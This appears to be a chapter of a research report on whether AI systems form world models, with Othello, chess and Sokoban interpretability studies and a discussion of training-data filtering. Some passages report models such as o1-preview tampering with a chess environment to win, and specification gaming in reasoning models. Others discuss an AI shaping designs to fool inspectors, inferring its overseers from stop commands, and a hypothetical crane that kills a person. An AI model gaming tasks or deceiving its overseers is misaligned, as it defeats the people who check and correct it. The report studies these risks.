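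This argument can be read as resting only on a definition of understanding, or as also making a prediction about performance. *On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding* (2023) explains that Bender and Koller define understanding as connecting words to what a speaker wants to communicate, and hold that a system with access only to words lacks understanding by definition. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021) therefore warns against citing their argument as a finding about how well particular models perform. But Guerzhoy (2024), in *Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus*, reads it as also predicting that complicated questions would necessarily expose how little the octopus understands, and the bear story makes sense only with some such prediction.

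The argument from definition does little to show that an AI couldn't plan a killing. Suppose the octopus's messages controlled a crane on A's island, and A replied with a description of what each message had done. The octopus could learn which message drops a crate on the spot where A sits. It might also have heard A and B discuss a sailor who died and sent no more messages. It could then predict that A would fall silent if it sent the message that drops the crate, without ever having seen a crane or a person. Bender and Koller could still deny that the octopus understood the word "death".

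Some critics also deny that text leaves a system so cut off from the world. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) observes that the octopus story is most persuasive if words can represent things only through causal or informational links to them. Words might instead represent things because the relations among words mirror the relations among things, as the lines on a railway map mirror the order of the stations. *The Singleton Fallacy* (2021) objects more broadly that arguments like Bender and Koller's collapse into dualism, which it calls defeatist for an applied science.

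Bender and Koller also ask, in a narrower thought experiment, whether a system that learns from text and photographs, but never learns which words go with which pictures, could answer a question about a photograph. *Do Vision and Language Models Share Concepts?* (2023) argues that this example is misleading, because separately trained language and vision models arrange their concepts in similar ways. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* adds that researchers can map a language model's representations of words onto a vision model's and retrieve the right visual concepts. This is good evidence that text carries information about how things look, but it doesn't show that the octopus could find the map by itself, since researchers usually fit one using some known pairs of words and pictures.

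### LeCun and Marcus

Yann LeCun, who won a Turing Award for his work on neural networks, is probably the most prominent critic of language models, yet he thinks advanced AI must have a world model. "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" (2022) describes a system that would propose several sequences of actions, predict the result of each with a learned world model and choose the one that best meets its objectives. At the end of 2025, LeCun left Meta to found a company that would build such systems. If he is right, today's language models may know less about killing than they appear to, but the systems that replace them would be built to predict what their actions cause. He expects those systems to be safe because of the goals and limits their designers would give them, not because they would lack knowledge.

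One of LeCun's arguments is that text contains too little information about the physical world. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the eyes send the brain 2 million bytes a second, that comes to

16,000 × 3,600 × 2,000,000 ≈ 1.15 × 10¹⁴ bytes

LeCun compares this with a large language model's training text, which is about the same size but would take a person hundreds of thousands of years to read. The comparison shows that sight is a rich source of data, but text could still contain the facts needed to plan a killing. Much visual data is repetitive, and few four-year-olds know how a contract works or what a hydraulic press does to a body.

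LeCun also argues that errors accumulate when a system produces one word after another. If each step has a probability p of staying on track, and errors are never corrected, the chance of n good steps is pⁿ. For a hundred steps, that is about 37% if p is 99% and about 90% if p is 99.9%. But language models that write software can run the program and fix it when it fails, so many of their errors aren't permanent.

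Alaswad, Alrahhal and colleagues (2026) make similar arguments in *Why We Need World Models for AGI*. They accept that language models contain some information about objects and places, but point out that next-word prediction doesn't force that information to be consistent or to update correctly after an action. Text is also ambiguous. "The manager has left" might mean that she has gone to lunch or resigned, and they doubt that more text will always settle such questions. Training on next-word prediction does reward a network for keeping track of people, as the story of the moved contract showed, so the disagreement is over how much of a world model that reward can produce.

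To test their view, Alaswad and colleagues wrote the rules of a new game, FLUX, in ordinary language and turned them into a simulator. Agents that received the exact game state and learned by reinforcement won about 79% of the time. Language models that worked from text won 11%, made illegal moves and lost track of the state. The winning agents had also trained on the game, so the result doesn't show how much of the gap came from practice and how much from having the state. The simulator's rules also came from text, so the text contained the information a world model would need.

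The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus puts more weight on failures of this kind. In a June 2025 essay about what he called generative AI's "failure to induce robust models of the world", he argued that language models lack stable internal records that they update as things change. His main example was chess. A language model can recite the rules correctly and then make an illegal move, which suggests that it isn't tracking the board properly. Marcus thinks developers should build explicit world models into AI systems, so his view also gives little reason to hope that advanced AI will never have one.

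### A collection of heuristics

One hypothesis is that language models answer many questions correctly without a coherent world model by using a large collection of heuristics, or rules of thumb, each of which works in a limited range of cases.

Suppose the factory AI needs to know whether the manager is in her office. It doesn't follow her movements, but it has five clues, such as whether her car is outside, whether her badge has opened the gate and whether her computer is on. Each clue is right 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, a majority vote of the five is right 94% of the time, and a majority vote of 21 such clues 99.9% of the time. Anyone who tested the AI on ordinary days would think it knew where she was.

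One day the manager lends her deputy her car, badge and office. The clues all become misleading at once, and the AI confidently reports that she is in. An AI with a model of her movements could have worked out from her email arranging this that she would be away. Heuristics can therefore work as well as a world model in familiar situations but fail badly when circumstances combine in a new way.

An AI's knowledge about death could be patchy in the same way, but that wouldn't necessarily make the AI safe. If it overlooked the police investigation, it might wrongly conclude that killing the manager would help.

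The difference between heuristics and a world model is also a matter of degree. A set of rules that correctly predicted the result of every action in every situation would be a world model, even if a clumsy one. Experiments with board games and street maps have tested how close trained networks come to this.

### Predictions, including some that failed

| View | What it predicts | What would count against it |
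|---|---|---|
| Brooks | Capable machines will mostly react to what they sense | The most capable machines plan with stored models of their surroundings |
| Bender and Koller, read as making a prediction | A system trained only on text will fail when it has to connect words to things | It gives useful answers to new problems of that kind |
| LeCun | Systems that learn from video and other sensory data will overtake language models at planning in the physical world | Language models plan well there, or his alternative does no better |
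| Marcus | Language models will keep losing track of changing situations | They track unfamiliar situations reliably without an explicit model built in |
| Collection of heuristics | Performance will drop sharply when familiar elements combine in new ways | Performance holds up, and changing one internal state changes all the answers that depend on it |

Some predictions about what language models can't do have failed. In 2020, Bender and Koller asked GPT-2, a language model from 2019, to complete "Three plus five equals". It couldn't, and they argued that the problem was beyond any pure language model. The same year, OpenAI researchers reported that GPT-3, trained only to predict text, got every two-digit addition in their test right after seeing examples. Current models also give sensible advice about bears. They have read a great deal by people who met bears, whereas the octopus had only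 the conversations of two islanders, so it may have failed partly because it had so little to read.

In a podcast interview in January 2022, LeCun asked what happens to an object on a table when somebody pushes the table. He believed that no text explains that the object moves too, so even a future "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn it. By 2023, language models were answering the question correctly. LeCun had underestimated what a network can learn about the physical world from text, though this mistake doesn't refute his broader claim about planning.

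In August 2020 Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis published a list of GPT-3's mistakes. In one example, a very thirsty person with a cold pours a little grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice. GPT-3 continued the story by having the person drink it and die. Later models correctly describe the mixture as harmless. Marcus responds to such progress by arguing that a model may learn the answer to a published example and still fail on a new one, so published examples are weak evidence for either side.

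## The case that a powerful AI could be kept ignorant of people

In 2017 a program with no information about people taught itself chess in a few hours and then beat one of the strongest chess engines in the world. Some researchers think a much more powerful AI could also be kept ignorant of people if its builders confined it to science or engineering and chose its training data carefully. Such an AI would not know that people exist, so it could not see killing them as useful.

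### How AlphaZero plays

The program was AlphaZero, built by DeepMind. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports that it played 100 games against the chess engine Stockfish, winning 28, drawing 72 and losing none. The same method also produced champions at Go and shogi, the Japanese form of chess.

AlphaZero has a world model of the board, because its programmers gave it the rules. It has to learn which positions are good, and for this it uses a neural network that takes a position s and produces two outputs:

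(p, v) = f(s)

Here p gives each move a probability, a first estimate of how promising the move is. v predicts the result of the game, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win.

Before each move, AlphaZero simulates many continuations of the game. It favours moves that the network rates as promising, that have led to good positions so far or that it has rarely tried. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network estimates v, and the estimate counts towards the average for each move that led there. Better moves therefore get more visits. After 800 simulations, a typical number in training, each move's share of the visits serves as its rating.

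AlphaZero learns by playing against itself. After each game, training adjusts the network to reduce

loss = (z − v)² − Σ π log p

where z is the actual result and π is each move's share of the visits. (The full formula also has a small penalty that keeps the network's internal numbers from growing too large.)

Suppose the search visited three moves 600, 150 and 50 times, the network's initial probabilities for them were 40%, 40% and 20%, and the network predicted v = 0.2 for a player who went on to win. The first term is then (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64, and the second, using natural logarithms, is about 0.96. If the initial probabilities had matched the shares of visits, the second term would have been about 0.70, its minimum. Training therefore moves the network's probabilities towards the search's visit shares and its predictions towards the actual results. A better network makes the next search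 better, and AlphaZero repeated this cycle over 44 million games of chess.

Nothing in this process refers to a player. The network's input is a stack of 119 grids, which record where the pieces stood in the last eight positions, which side is to move and a few facts the rules require, such as whether castling is still legal. Its output covers 4,672 possible moves. AlphaZero does predict its opponent's replies by using the same network to choose moves for the other side, but it doesn't model the opponent as someone who has a body, gets tired or can leave the room.

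If a human opponent died during a game, the organisers might award AlphaZero the win. But AlphaZero's simulations could not include the death, and none of its moves could cause it. More training would make AlphaZero better at chess without changing this. The theorems about capable agents are consistent with such ignorance, because they show only that an agent must know about what its tasks test.

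AlphaZero can only play board games, however, so it is not powerful in the sense that worries people. The case for keeping a powerful AI ignorant of people depends on whether a system could be as narrow as AlphaZero and still be useful enough to build.

### Designing AI without models of people

Ramana Kumar of DeepMind and Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, argued in *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019) for more work on advanced AI systems that operate without any model of human thinking or preferences. They observed that most practical safety research aimed instead to teach AI systems what people want or approve of.

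One of their reasons is that an AI that understands its inspectors is harder to inspect. They imagine asking an advanced AI to design a transit system for a new city. Suppose that half its designs are good, and that every good design looks good to the inspectors. If the AI knows nothing about people, perhaps one bad design in ten also looks good. Out of 100 designs, 50 good ones and 5 bad ones pass, so a design that passes has a 91% chance of being good. If the AI has instead learned what inspectors like and makes every design appealing, all 100 pass, and a design that passes has only the 50% chance of being good that it had before the inspection.

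Kumar and Garrabrant also worry that a programming error could reverse an AI's objective. An AI meant to solve puzzles would then merely fail to solve them, but an AI meant to satisfy people might aim for whatever they most dislike. An AI with a good psychological model of people could also work out which mistakes they tend to make and how to manipulate them. A sufficiently detailed model of a person might itself be able to suffer.

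They do not discuss killing, but the argument extends to it easily. An AI that has no concept of a manager can't plan her death, even if a bug gives it a terrible goal. This protection would not depend on the AI having good values.

Evan Hubinger, another safety researcher, described a version of the idea called STEM AI in his 2020 overview of eleven proposals for building safe advanced AI. Developers would train a system only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and use tools that examine its internal activity to check that it wasn't thinking about anything else. Kumar and Garrabrant suggest that an AI trained in a computer-generated world would be much less likely to develop models of people than one trained on human text and video.

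The approach has serious drawbacks, many of which Kumar and Garrabrant list themselves. People often leave important things out when they specify a task, and an AI that understands people can fill in some of the gaps. An ignorant AI that designs a factory might vent solvent fumes into the canteen. Its builders could set a limit on fumes at those coordinates without mentioning people, but they would have to anticipate every such hazard. They would also have to give up much of their supervision of how the AI reasons, because an AI that learns from people's corrections learns something about people.

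It is also unclear what an AI ignorant of people would be used for. Kumar and Garrabrant's examples are proving theorems and building objects atom by atom. Both would be major achievements, but somebody would still have to work out how to use the results well. Kumar and Garrabrant do not claim that their case is decisive. They think developers should decide early whether an AI will model people, because it should have either a very good model of people or none.

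### What filtering the training data achieves

Developers can try to keep a language model ignorant of a subject by removing it from the training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried this with biological knowledge related to weapons. They used a language model to extract key terms from 24,453 documents on the subject. Their stronger filter then removed every training document that contained at least two of the terms, about 8% of those in the main stage of training and 9% in a shorter final stage. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, on what remained.

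On one test of the removed knowledge, the filtered models did no better than chance, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. The models remained largely ignorant even after 10,000 further steps of training on 300 million tokens, or fragments of text, about the missing subject. That was more than ten times as much training as safeguards added after pretraining had withstood.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medicine more precisely, by filtering out individual tokens instead of whole documents, and tried to leave the rest of biology intact. Their largest model had 1.8 billion parameters and scored at about chance on two sets of medical exam questions. It predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. When whole documents were filtered out instead, the figure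 was about 1/30. Both kinds of filtering worked better on larger models, which is some evidence against the worry that a larger model will work out whatever is missing.

An AI that had never read a medical text could still learn about death from other writing, though medicine includes much of what it could learn about how people die. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering training data works for precise facts found in a small share of documents. Knowledge of people is in nearly all documents, so a filter thorough enough to remove it would leave almost nothing written by humans. A model can also learn from the small amounts of text that a filter misses. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2 picked up some French from short phrases scattered through English documents.

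A more modest plan would leave people in the data but remove discussion of AI, so that the system learned less about shutdown, replacement and how an AI might resist them. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested how this affects behaviour. They trained four models of 6.9 billion parameters on different mixtures of text. They then told each model that it was an AI assistant and asked it thousands of questions with two possible actions, one of them misaligned (contrary to what its developers would want). In one question, an AI designing its successor must decide whether to make it loyal to the developers' goals or to the AI's own.

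| Training text | Misaligned choices, questions whose scenarios the added stories covered | Misaligned choices, other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Removing the discussion helped, but adding good examples helped much more. Many of the added stories describe an AI that considers a harmful action and then rejects it, so the best-behaved model was trained on more text about such actions than the filtered one. After the models were further trained to follow instructions and prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on the good examples still chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text.

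These figures show which option a small model picks when answering written questions. A model that guessed would pick the misaligned option half the time, so the 45% for ordinary text may reflect confusion as much as bad intentions. The experiment tested whether models choose to do harm, and it doesn't show that any of them had become unable to recognise how harm could be useful. It does weaken the assumption that a system will behave worse the more it has read about bad behaviour.

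### How an ignorant AI could learn about people

If a company trained an AI to design gearboxes on physics, materials and simulated machines, with no human writing, the AI could still find traces of its makers. Handles come in a narrow range of sizes and take a narrow range of force to turn. Software contains names and comments that don't affect how it runs. Kumar and Garrabrant point out that even abstract puzzles carry some information about whoever designed them.

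If the AI also runs machines, it will see interruptions. Suppose ten unexplained stop commands arrive in a year, all during the same 40 hours of the week. If stops were equally likely at any hour, the chance of this would be (40/168)¹⁰, about one in 1.7 million. If the stops also tended to follow a faulty batch, a timer alone could not explain them. A good learner would suspect that something outside it keeps a weekly schedule, watches its output and can switch it off.

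The AI still wouldn't know that whatever sends the stop commands has a body, or that a hydraulic press could destroy it. The AI might learn more by experimenting, but an experiment that showed that people can die would probably alert the people running the factory.

Trained language models can combine scattered hints of this sort. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), researchers gave a model thousands of statements of the distance or direction from a place called "City 50337" to known cities, all at least 2,000 kilometres away. No statement named the city, but the model could say that it was Paris and answer questions about the country it was in and what people ate there. The researchers call the ability unreliable, particularly in smaller models faced with complicated patterns. The model had also read about Paris in pretraining, so it only needed to connect the hints to a concept it already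 had. An AI with no concept of a person would have to invent one, which is probably much harder.

A simpler way to end the AI's ignorance would be to give it something to read. O'Brien and colleagues asked their filtered models 1,000 questions about the missing biology, each with a passage that contained the answer. The models answered well because they could still use the facts once they were given them. An AI that designs gearboxes and can't read would be safer in this respect, but its owners might connect it to a language model to give it instructions in English. The combined system would know about people even if the gearbox AI alone did not.

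Companies have strong commercial reasons to make such connections. A company that wants an AI to order steel, answer customers or negotiate with a supplier needs it to predict what people will do. The factory AI could not do its present job without reading the manager's email. Kumar and Garrabrant accept that modelling people may be the best way to perform well at many tasks. A developer that refused to build AI that models people would have to compete with developers that were willing to, or persuade them all to stop.

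Keeping an AI ignorant of people therefore looks feasible for narrow systems that solve technical problems in isolation, but much less feasible for an AI that does most of the work people are paid to do. The most capable general systems today are first trained on human text.

### Language models at the chessboard

Many language models know both the rules of chess and that a computer game is a program running on a machine. In early 2025 Palisade Research asked seven of them to win against Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any of them, and gave them access to the computer that ran the game. TIME reported that, in hundreds of trials with each model, OpenAI's o1-preview tried to cheat by tampering with the game 37% of the time and succeeded in 6% of trials. DeepSeek's R1 tried 11% of the time and never succeeded. The other five tried only when the researchers gave them a hint, or not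 at all.

The rates are approximate. Companies can change their models without telling anyone, and o1-preview cheated more often in preliminary tests. Heavy demand on R1's servers also reduced its thinking time.

AlphaZero is a far better chess player than o1-preview, but it could not have cheated in this way, because it models only chess positions and can only make legal moves. o1-preview's model of the task included the software around the board, and it could act on that software, so it could find ways to win that were not chess moves. An AI that also modeled the people who run the software would have more options to consider, and some of them could involve harming those people.

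The opponent in the experiment was a program, so no person was at risk. Having a broader model of the task also did not determine what a system would do. OpenAI's o1, a more powerful successor to o1-preview, very probably knew just as well that a game on a computer can be altered, but it did not try to cheat. TIME reports that OpenAI may have tightened the restrictions on its newer models, but that it is unclear whether this stopped only cheating at chess or made them less deceptive in general.

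Newer models still have this problem. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) examines specification gaming, in which a system satisfies the wording of its task in a way its designers did not intend. The researchers found it in reasoning models from every leading AI company, although in most of their test situations at least one model rarely did it. Reinforcement learning that trains models to reason increased it substantially, and so did letting a model reason for longer. The researchers had no access to the companies' training environments, so they could not tell how far the models were repeating tricks that had earned reward in training and how far the models' general way of reasoning led them to new ones.

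## Evidence on whether trained networks contain models of their world

The theorems about capable agents do not establish whether an agent's own network computes a world model. To find out, researchers have examined the internal activity of trained networks and tested how well the networks solve unfamiliar problems. Most of this work uses games and puzzles, because researchers know the true state of the game or puzzle at every step.

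### Reading, editing and changing

To find out whether the factory AI keeps track of when the manager is on site, researchers could record the network's activity on days when she is in and days when she is away, then train a probe to tell the two apart. If the probe works on new days, the activity contains information about whether she is there. But, as with the robot vacuum cleaner, the network may not use that information.

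The probe may also compute the information itself instead of finding it in the network. If the AI's input lists every badge swipe at the gate, the network's activity will contain information about the swipes, and a powerful probe could learn to match the manager's entries with her exits even if the network never did. Researchers guard against this by keeping probes very simple and by trying the same probe on an untrained network, whose activity also contains information about the input.

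Editing the network's activity is a stronger test. The researchers change the internal state from "in" to "away", leave the input unchanged, and see whether the AI sends the safety certificate to the manager's deputy. If it does, the network uses that state for at least this decision. It might also rely on other cues, and the state might be wrong in situations that never came up in training.

The most demanding test is to change the world or the task. For example, the manager might move to another building, or the AI might have to answer a kind of question that nobody has asked it before. A network with a good model should succeed, while one that relies on heuristics will often fail. But a network can also succeed because the new situation resembles its training data more than the researchers realise, and it can fail despite having a model because it cannot apply that model to the new task.

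### A network that learned Othello from lists of moves

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model on the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. A list of the moves so far shows which squares are full, but working out the colours requires following every capture.

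The network was trained only on lists of moves from 20 million games in which the players chose legal moves at random. Each move was one of 60 arbitrary labels, and the network was not told that a board existed. After training, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% for an untrained network. To check that it wasn't repeating memorised games, the researchers trained another network on data that excluded every game beginning with a particular one of the four possible opening moves. This second network's top prediction was illegal 0.02% of the time on games it had never seen.

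They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. A small two-layer network used as a probe was wrong only 1.7% of the time on the most informative layer. The same kind of probe was wrong about 26% of the time on an untrained network, so the low error rate on the trained network could not be due mainly to the probe itself. But a linear probe, which can only add up the network's activity using fixed weights, was wrong at least 20% of the time on the trained network. This left open how much the two-layer probe's extra power contributed to its accuracy.

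A year later, *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) explained why linear probes had failed. The network records each disc as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), so its label for a black disc changes every turn. A linear probe can't reverse its output on alternate turns. When Nanda and colleagues trained linear probes to detect "mine" and "yours" instead of "black" and "white", accuracy rose from about 75% to as much as 99.6%.

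A failed probe can therefore mean that researchers looked for the wrong feature. For instance, the factory AI might sort staff by who can approve a purchase, which a probe for job titles could miss. A successful probe can also be less impressive than it looks. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found that a linear probe works even on an Othello network with a single layer, which suggests that a network needs little computation to represent the board in a form a probe can read.

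The editing experiments are better evidence. Li and colleagues changed the colour of one disc in the network's internal board and compared its predictions with the moves that would be legal on the altered board. The edit reduced the average number of mistakes, counting both illegal moves and missing legal ones, from 2.68 to 0.12. The edits worked just as well on boards that no legal game could produce, so the network could not have learned the legal moves for those positions from examples. Nanda and colleagues got a similar result by simply adding the "mine" direction to the network's activity.

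Nanda and colleagues also found that the network's internal representation of the board doesn't explain all of its behavior. From about the middle of the game, the correct legal moves often appear at an earlier layer than the correct board. Late in the game, most empty squares are legal moves, so a cruder rule may be enough to predict them. Editing the board representation still changed the predictions as expected in the endgame, with an average of 0.11 mistakes. The network seems to combine a world model with shortcuts, so evidence for one is not evidence against the other.

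Yuan and Søgaard (2025) repeated the experiment in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, training seven language models, including versions of LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, on Othello. They report that all seven models learned the layout of the board and that their learned features were very similar. They consider this much stronger evidence than the original study, which used only one type of network.

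### Chess games played by people

Random legal moves are unusual data, because nobody in those games is trying to win. Li and colleagues also trained a network on human championship games, with worse results. This network predicted an illegal move about 5% of the time, and the best probe was wrong about 9% of the time. Later attempts to edit the network's internal board also went poorly.

Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, suspected that the Othello network had been trained on too few games. He trained a network with 50 million parameters on 16 million human games from the chess website Lichess, over 100 times as many games as were used for the Othello network. Its only task was to predict the next character in the written record of a game. The network made legal moves 99.8% of the time. It wasn't copying old games,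 since all 100 of its games that he checked differed from every training game by the tenth turn.

A linear probe identified the contents of a square correctly 99.6% of the time, compared with about 75% for a probe on an untrained network. Karvonen then deleted a piece from the network's internal board just as the network was about to move it, leaving the written record unchanged. Without the edit, 41% of the network's moves would have been legal on a board with the piece removed, and most of the illegal ones moved the missing piece. With the edit, 92% were legal. The edit was imprecise and also blurred the positions of some other pieces.

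The network had also learned something about the players' skill. A probe could distinguish games by weak players from games by strong ones 90.5% of the time, compared with 69% on an untrained network. Nobody had trained the network to judge skill, but weak and strong players make different moves, so an estimate of skill helps it predict the next move.

Karvonen changed how well the network played by altering this internal estimate. In games that started with 20 random moves, raising the estimate increased the network's win rate against a weak setting of Stockfish from 17% to 43%. He suggests that the random moves had led the network to predict the play of unskilled people. In ordinary games, lowering the estimate cut the win rate from 70% to 12%.

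A network trained only on records of what people did therefore inferred something about those people and used it. But a skill rating is still very far from a model of someone's beliefs and plans.

### Planning in a box-pushing puzzle

The Othello and chess networks learned to continue games, not to bring about a result. Bush, Chung and colleagues looked for planning in a model-free agent that plays the puzzle game Sokoban (*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, 2025). The player moves around a small walled grid and pushes four boxes onto four targets. Boxes can't be pulled, so a box pushed into a corner stays there, and one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable.

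Bush and colleagues count an agent as planning if it forms possible sequences of actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets the results influence what it does.

The researchers trained a linear probe to predict, for each square, which way the agent would next push a box off it, if at all. A second probe predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto the square. Probes that used the agent's internal activity did far better than probes given only the board, which suggests that the probes weren't solving the puzzle themselves. The decoded pushes mostly formed connected routes from boxes to targets. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five turns before acting, the decoded plans became more accurate.

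To test whether the agent used these plans, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. They then edited the agent's activity to erase the short route and add the start of the long one.

| Edit at the agent's final layer | Agent followed the long route | Same test with random edits |
|---|---|---|
| To the agent's own path | 98.8% | 27.8% |
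| To the path of a box | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The edits show that the plans influence behaviour. The evidence that the agent evaluates its plans is less direct. It comes mainly from examples in which the agent started to form an obvious route, then switched to another when the first turned out to be blocked or worse.

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) traced much of the mechanism in another agent of the same type. Its activity is arranged in 96 grids, each with one number for every square of the board. A high number in one grid might mean that a box on that square will be pushed right. Connections between the grids extend a planned route one square at a time, in the direction a push would move the box. These connections therefore contain part of a model of what the agent's actions do.

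The agent extends routes forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. When a route reaches a wall, the numbers turn negative and the negative values spread back along the route, erasing its last few steps so that another route can replace them. Taufeeque and colleagues found that 59 of the 96 sheets carry parts of the plan. Wiping the stored contents of those 59 cut the agent's success rate by about 58%, while wiping the other 37 cut it by about 11%. Strengthening the connections that extend routes allowed an agent trained only on 10-by-10 boards to solve a 40-by-40 level. The researchers also found the same mechanism in four other trained networks.

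This is some of the clearest evidence that training for results alone can produce a world model that an agent uses to plan. But the setting was favourable, because the agent could see the whole board, had only four moves, and used a network already laid out as a grid. Bush and colleagues say it remains unknown whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

### Correct directions from an impossible map

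A network can also perform well with a badly distorted model of its world. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained networks on directions for Manhattan taxi journeys. The networks were given only lists of turns, not the street map, which had 4,580 intersections joined by 9,846 stretches of street. After training, they predicted a valid turn nearly 100% of the time and usually found the shortest route between two intersections. Their internal activity also appeared to encode the taxi's current location.

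The researchers then used the networks' directions to reconstruct the street map they implied. The map looked little like Manhattan and contained flyovers and streets at impossible angles. The networks' ability to find routes also broke down when the researchers forced them to take detours. Tests of next-turn accuracy and probes for location would not have revealed the problem.

Vafa and colleagues explain why predicting the next step well is weak evidence with a version of the game Connect 4. Players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, and continue until every column is full. A program that picks a column at random, with no information about the board, makes only legal moves unless a column is full. If each column can hold anything from 0 to 1,000 discs, the share of possible boards with no full column is

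(1000/1001)⁷ ≈ 99.3%

The program would therefore get almost every board right without any model of the game. A network can predict the valid next steps almost perfectly and still have recovered very little of the model, although one that predicts them perfectly in every situation must have recovered all of it.

The paper proposes two better measures. The first checks whether the network allows the same onward journeys after two routes that end at the same corner. The second checks whether, when two routes end at different corners, the network allows some onward journeys after one route that it rejects after the other. Testing longer journeys matters because two corners can allow the same next turn and differ only several streets later.

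A follow-up, *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026), suggests that part of the problem is that networks are trained to predict only one step at a time. Training them to predict several steps at once made their internal states for different routes to the same place more alike, as a coherent map requires, but it also taught them shortcuts that didn't exist.

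Suppose one route in the training data goes from A through C to E, and another from B through D to E. A network trained to predict two steps ahead learns that both C and D lead to E. Zhong and colleagues found that, in a tiny model, this training also strengthened a connection from A to D, although no route in the data went from A to D. They reduced the problem by also training the network to make its predicted internal states match the states it would reach at each later step. They report that this produced more valid routes and made the networks more robust to disruptions, including on the Manhattan data.

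### Predicting orbits without gravity

A network can make accurate predictions and still lack the knowledge that would let it answer a different question. In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which let astronomers predict where a planet would be. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force between each planet and the sun,

F = GMm / r²

where M and m are the masses of the sun and the planet, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. At half the distance, the force is four times as strong. Newton's law also answers questions that the ellipses alone do not, such as how strongly the sun pulls on a planet.

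Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a network on simulated orbits. It accurately predicted the paths of planets, even in solar systems it hadn't seen. They then trained it a little further to predict the force on each planet. If it had learned something like Newton's law, it should have needed few examples, but its predictions were poor, and the formula that best described them was nonsense. It also behaved as if different laws of gravity applied in different samples of solar systems.

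The researchers used a more general version of this test on Othello. They gave each board position an arbitrary label, 0 or 1, trained a network on a few examples, and checked how it labelled the rest. They repeated this with many sets of labels. A network that uses the board position should give the same label to two lists of moves that lead to the same position, and should often give different labels to lists that lead to different positions. The networks tended to give the same label to positions with the same legal next moves, even when the discs were arranged differently.

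This complicates the earlier Othello results but doesn't overturn them. A network could compute the board, use it to find the legal moves, and still rely on the legal moves when learning something new. Vafa and colleagues conclude that their networks behave as if they had learned separate heuristics for each task. They also found that networks that relied more on the true state adapted better to new tasks that depended on it.

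The orbit test is demanding, because a network could contain information about the forces without easily learning to use it from a few examples. But an AI facing an unfamiliar situation would also need to use what it knows without much extra training. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), which investigates why the network failed, notes that the forces didn't appear even in a network the size of GPT-2 trained on 20 billion tokens. According to its subtitle, the kind of world model a network learns depends on inductive biases, the assumptions that lead a learner to prefer some explanations of its data over others. If that is right, more data of the same kind might not have helped.

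### Language models that predict what an action will do

Tests on larger language models can cover situations closer to ordinary life. In *From Word to World*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked language models to act as simulators. Each model received a description of a situation and an action, such as opening a drawer, and had to predict how a text-based environment would respond. The table shows how often the predictions exactly matched the real response.

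| Environment | Claude Sonnet 4.5, no examples | Claude Sonnet 4.5, three examples | Qwen2.5-7B after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household tasks | 65% | 77% | 99.9% |
| Science experiments | 57% | 73% | 98.6% |
| Text adventures | 18% | 49% | 70.6% |
| Online shopping | 59% | 57% | 79.1% |

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on tens of thousands of recorded episodes from each environment. Its success shows that a language model can learn the rules of a simple world very accurately. Claude's figures are lower partly because the scoring was strict, and a correct prediction in different words could count as wrong. For example, GPT-5 matched only 13% of responses in the science environment without examples but 49% with three, and three examples are unlikely to have taught it much science.

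Small errors could still add up over a long plan. To check this, the researchers let AI agents attempt tasks inside the trained Qwen simulator, then replayed the agents' actions in the real environment. For household tasks, the replayed actions succeeded about 96% as often as agents acting directly in the real environment. For online shopping the figure was 67%, probably because search results vary so much. Li, Wang and colleagues also found that checking a risky action in such a simulator first can help an agent avoid mistakes it can't undo.

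Predicting the next event is easier than describing how a whole situation works. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning*, Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues (2026) asked five language models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, to turn written descriptions into formal models that a planning program could use. Each formal model had to list the people or machines involved, what they could do and what would follow. The researchers had written reference models of nine simple games for comparison.

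Of the 135 models written for those games, 134 passed checks for whether they ran and were internally consistent, but only 28 matched the reference exactly. The most common fault was extra structure. In one game, Claude Opus 5 added bids that the description ruled out and produced a model with 101 states. In more open-ended situations, most of the language models instead left out things they should have included.

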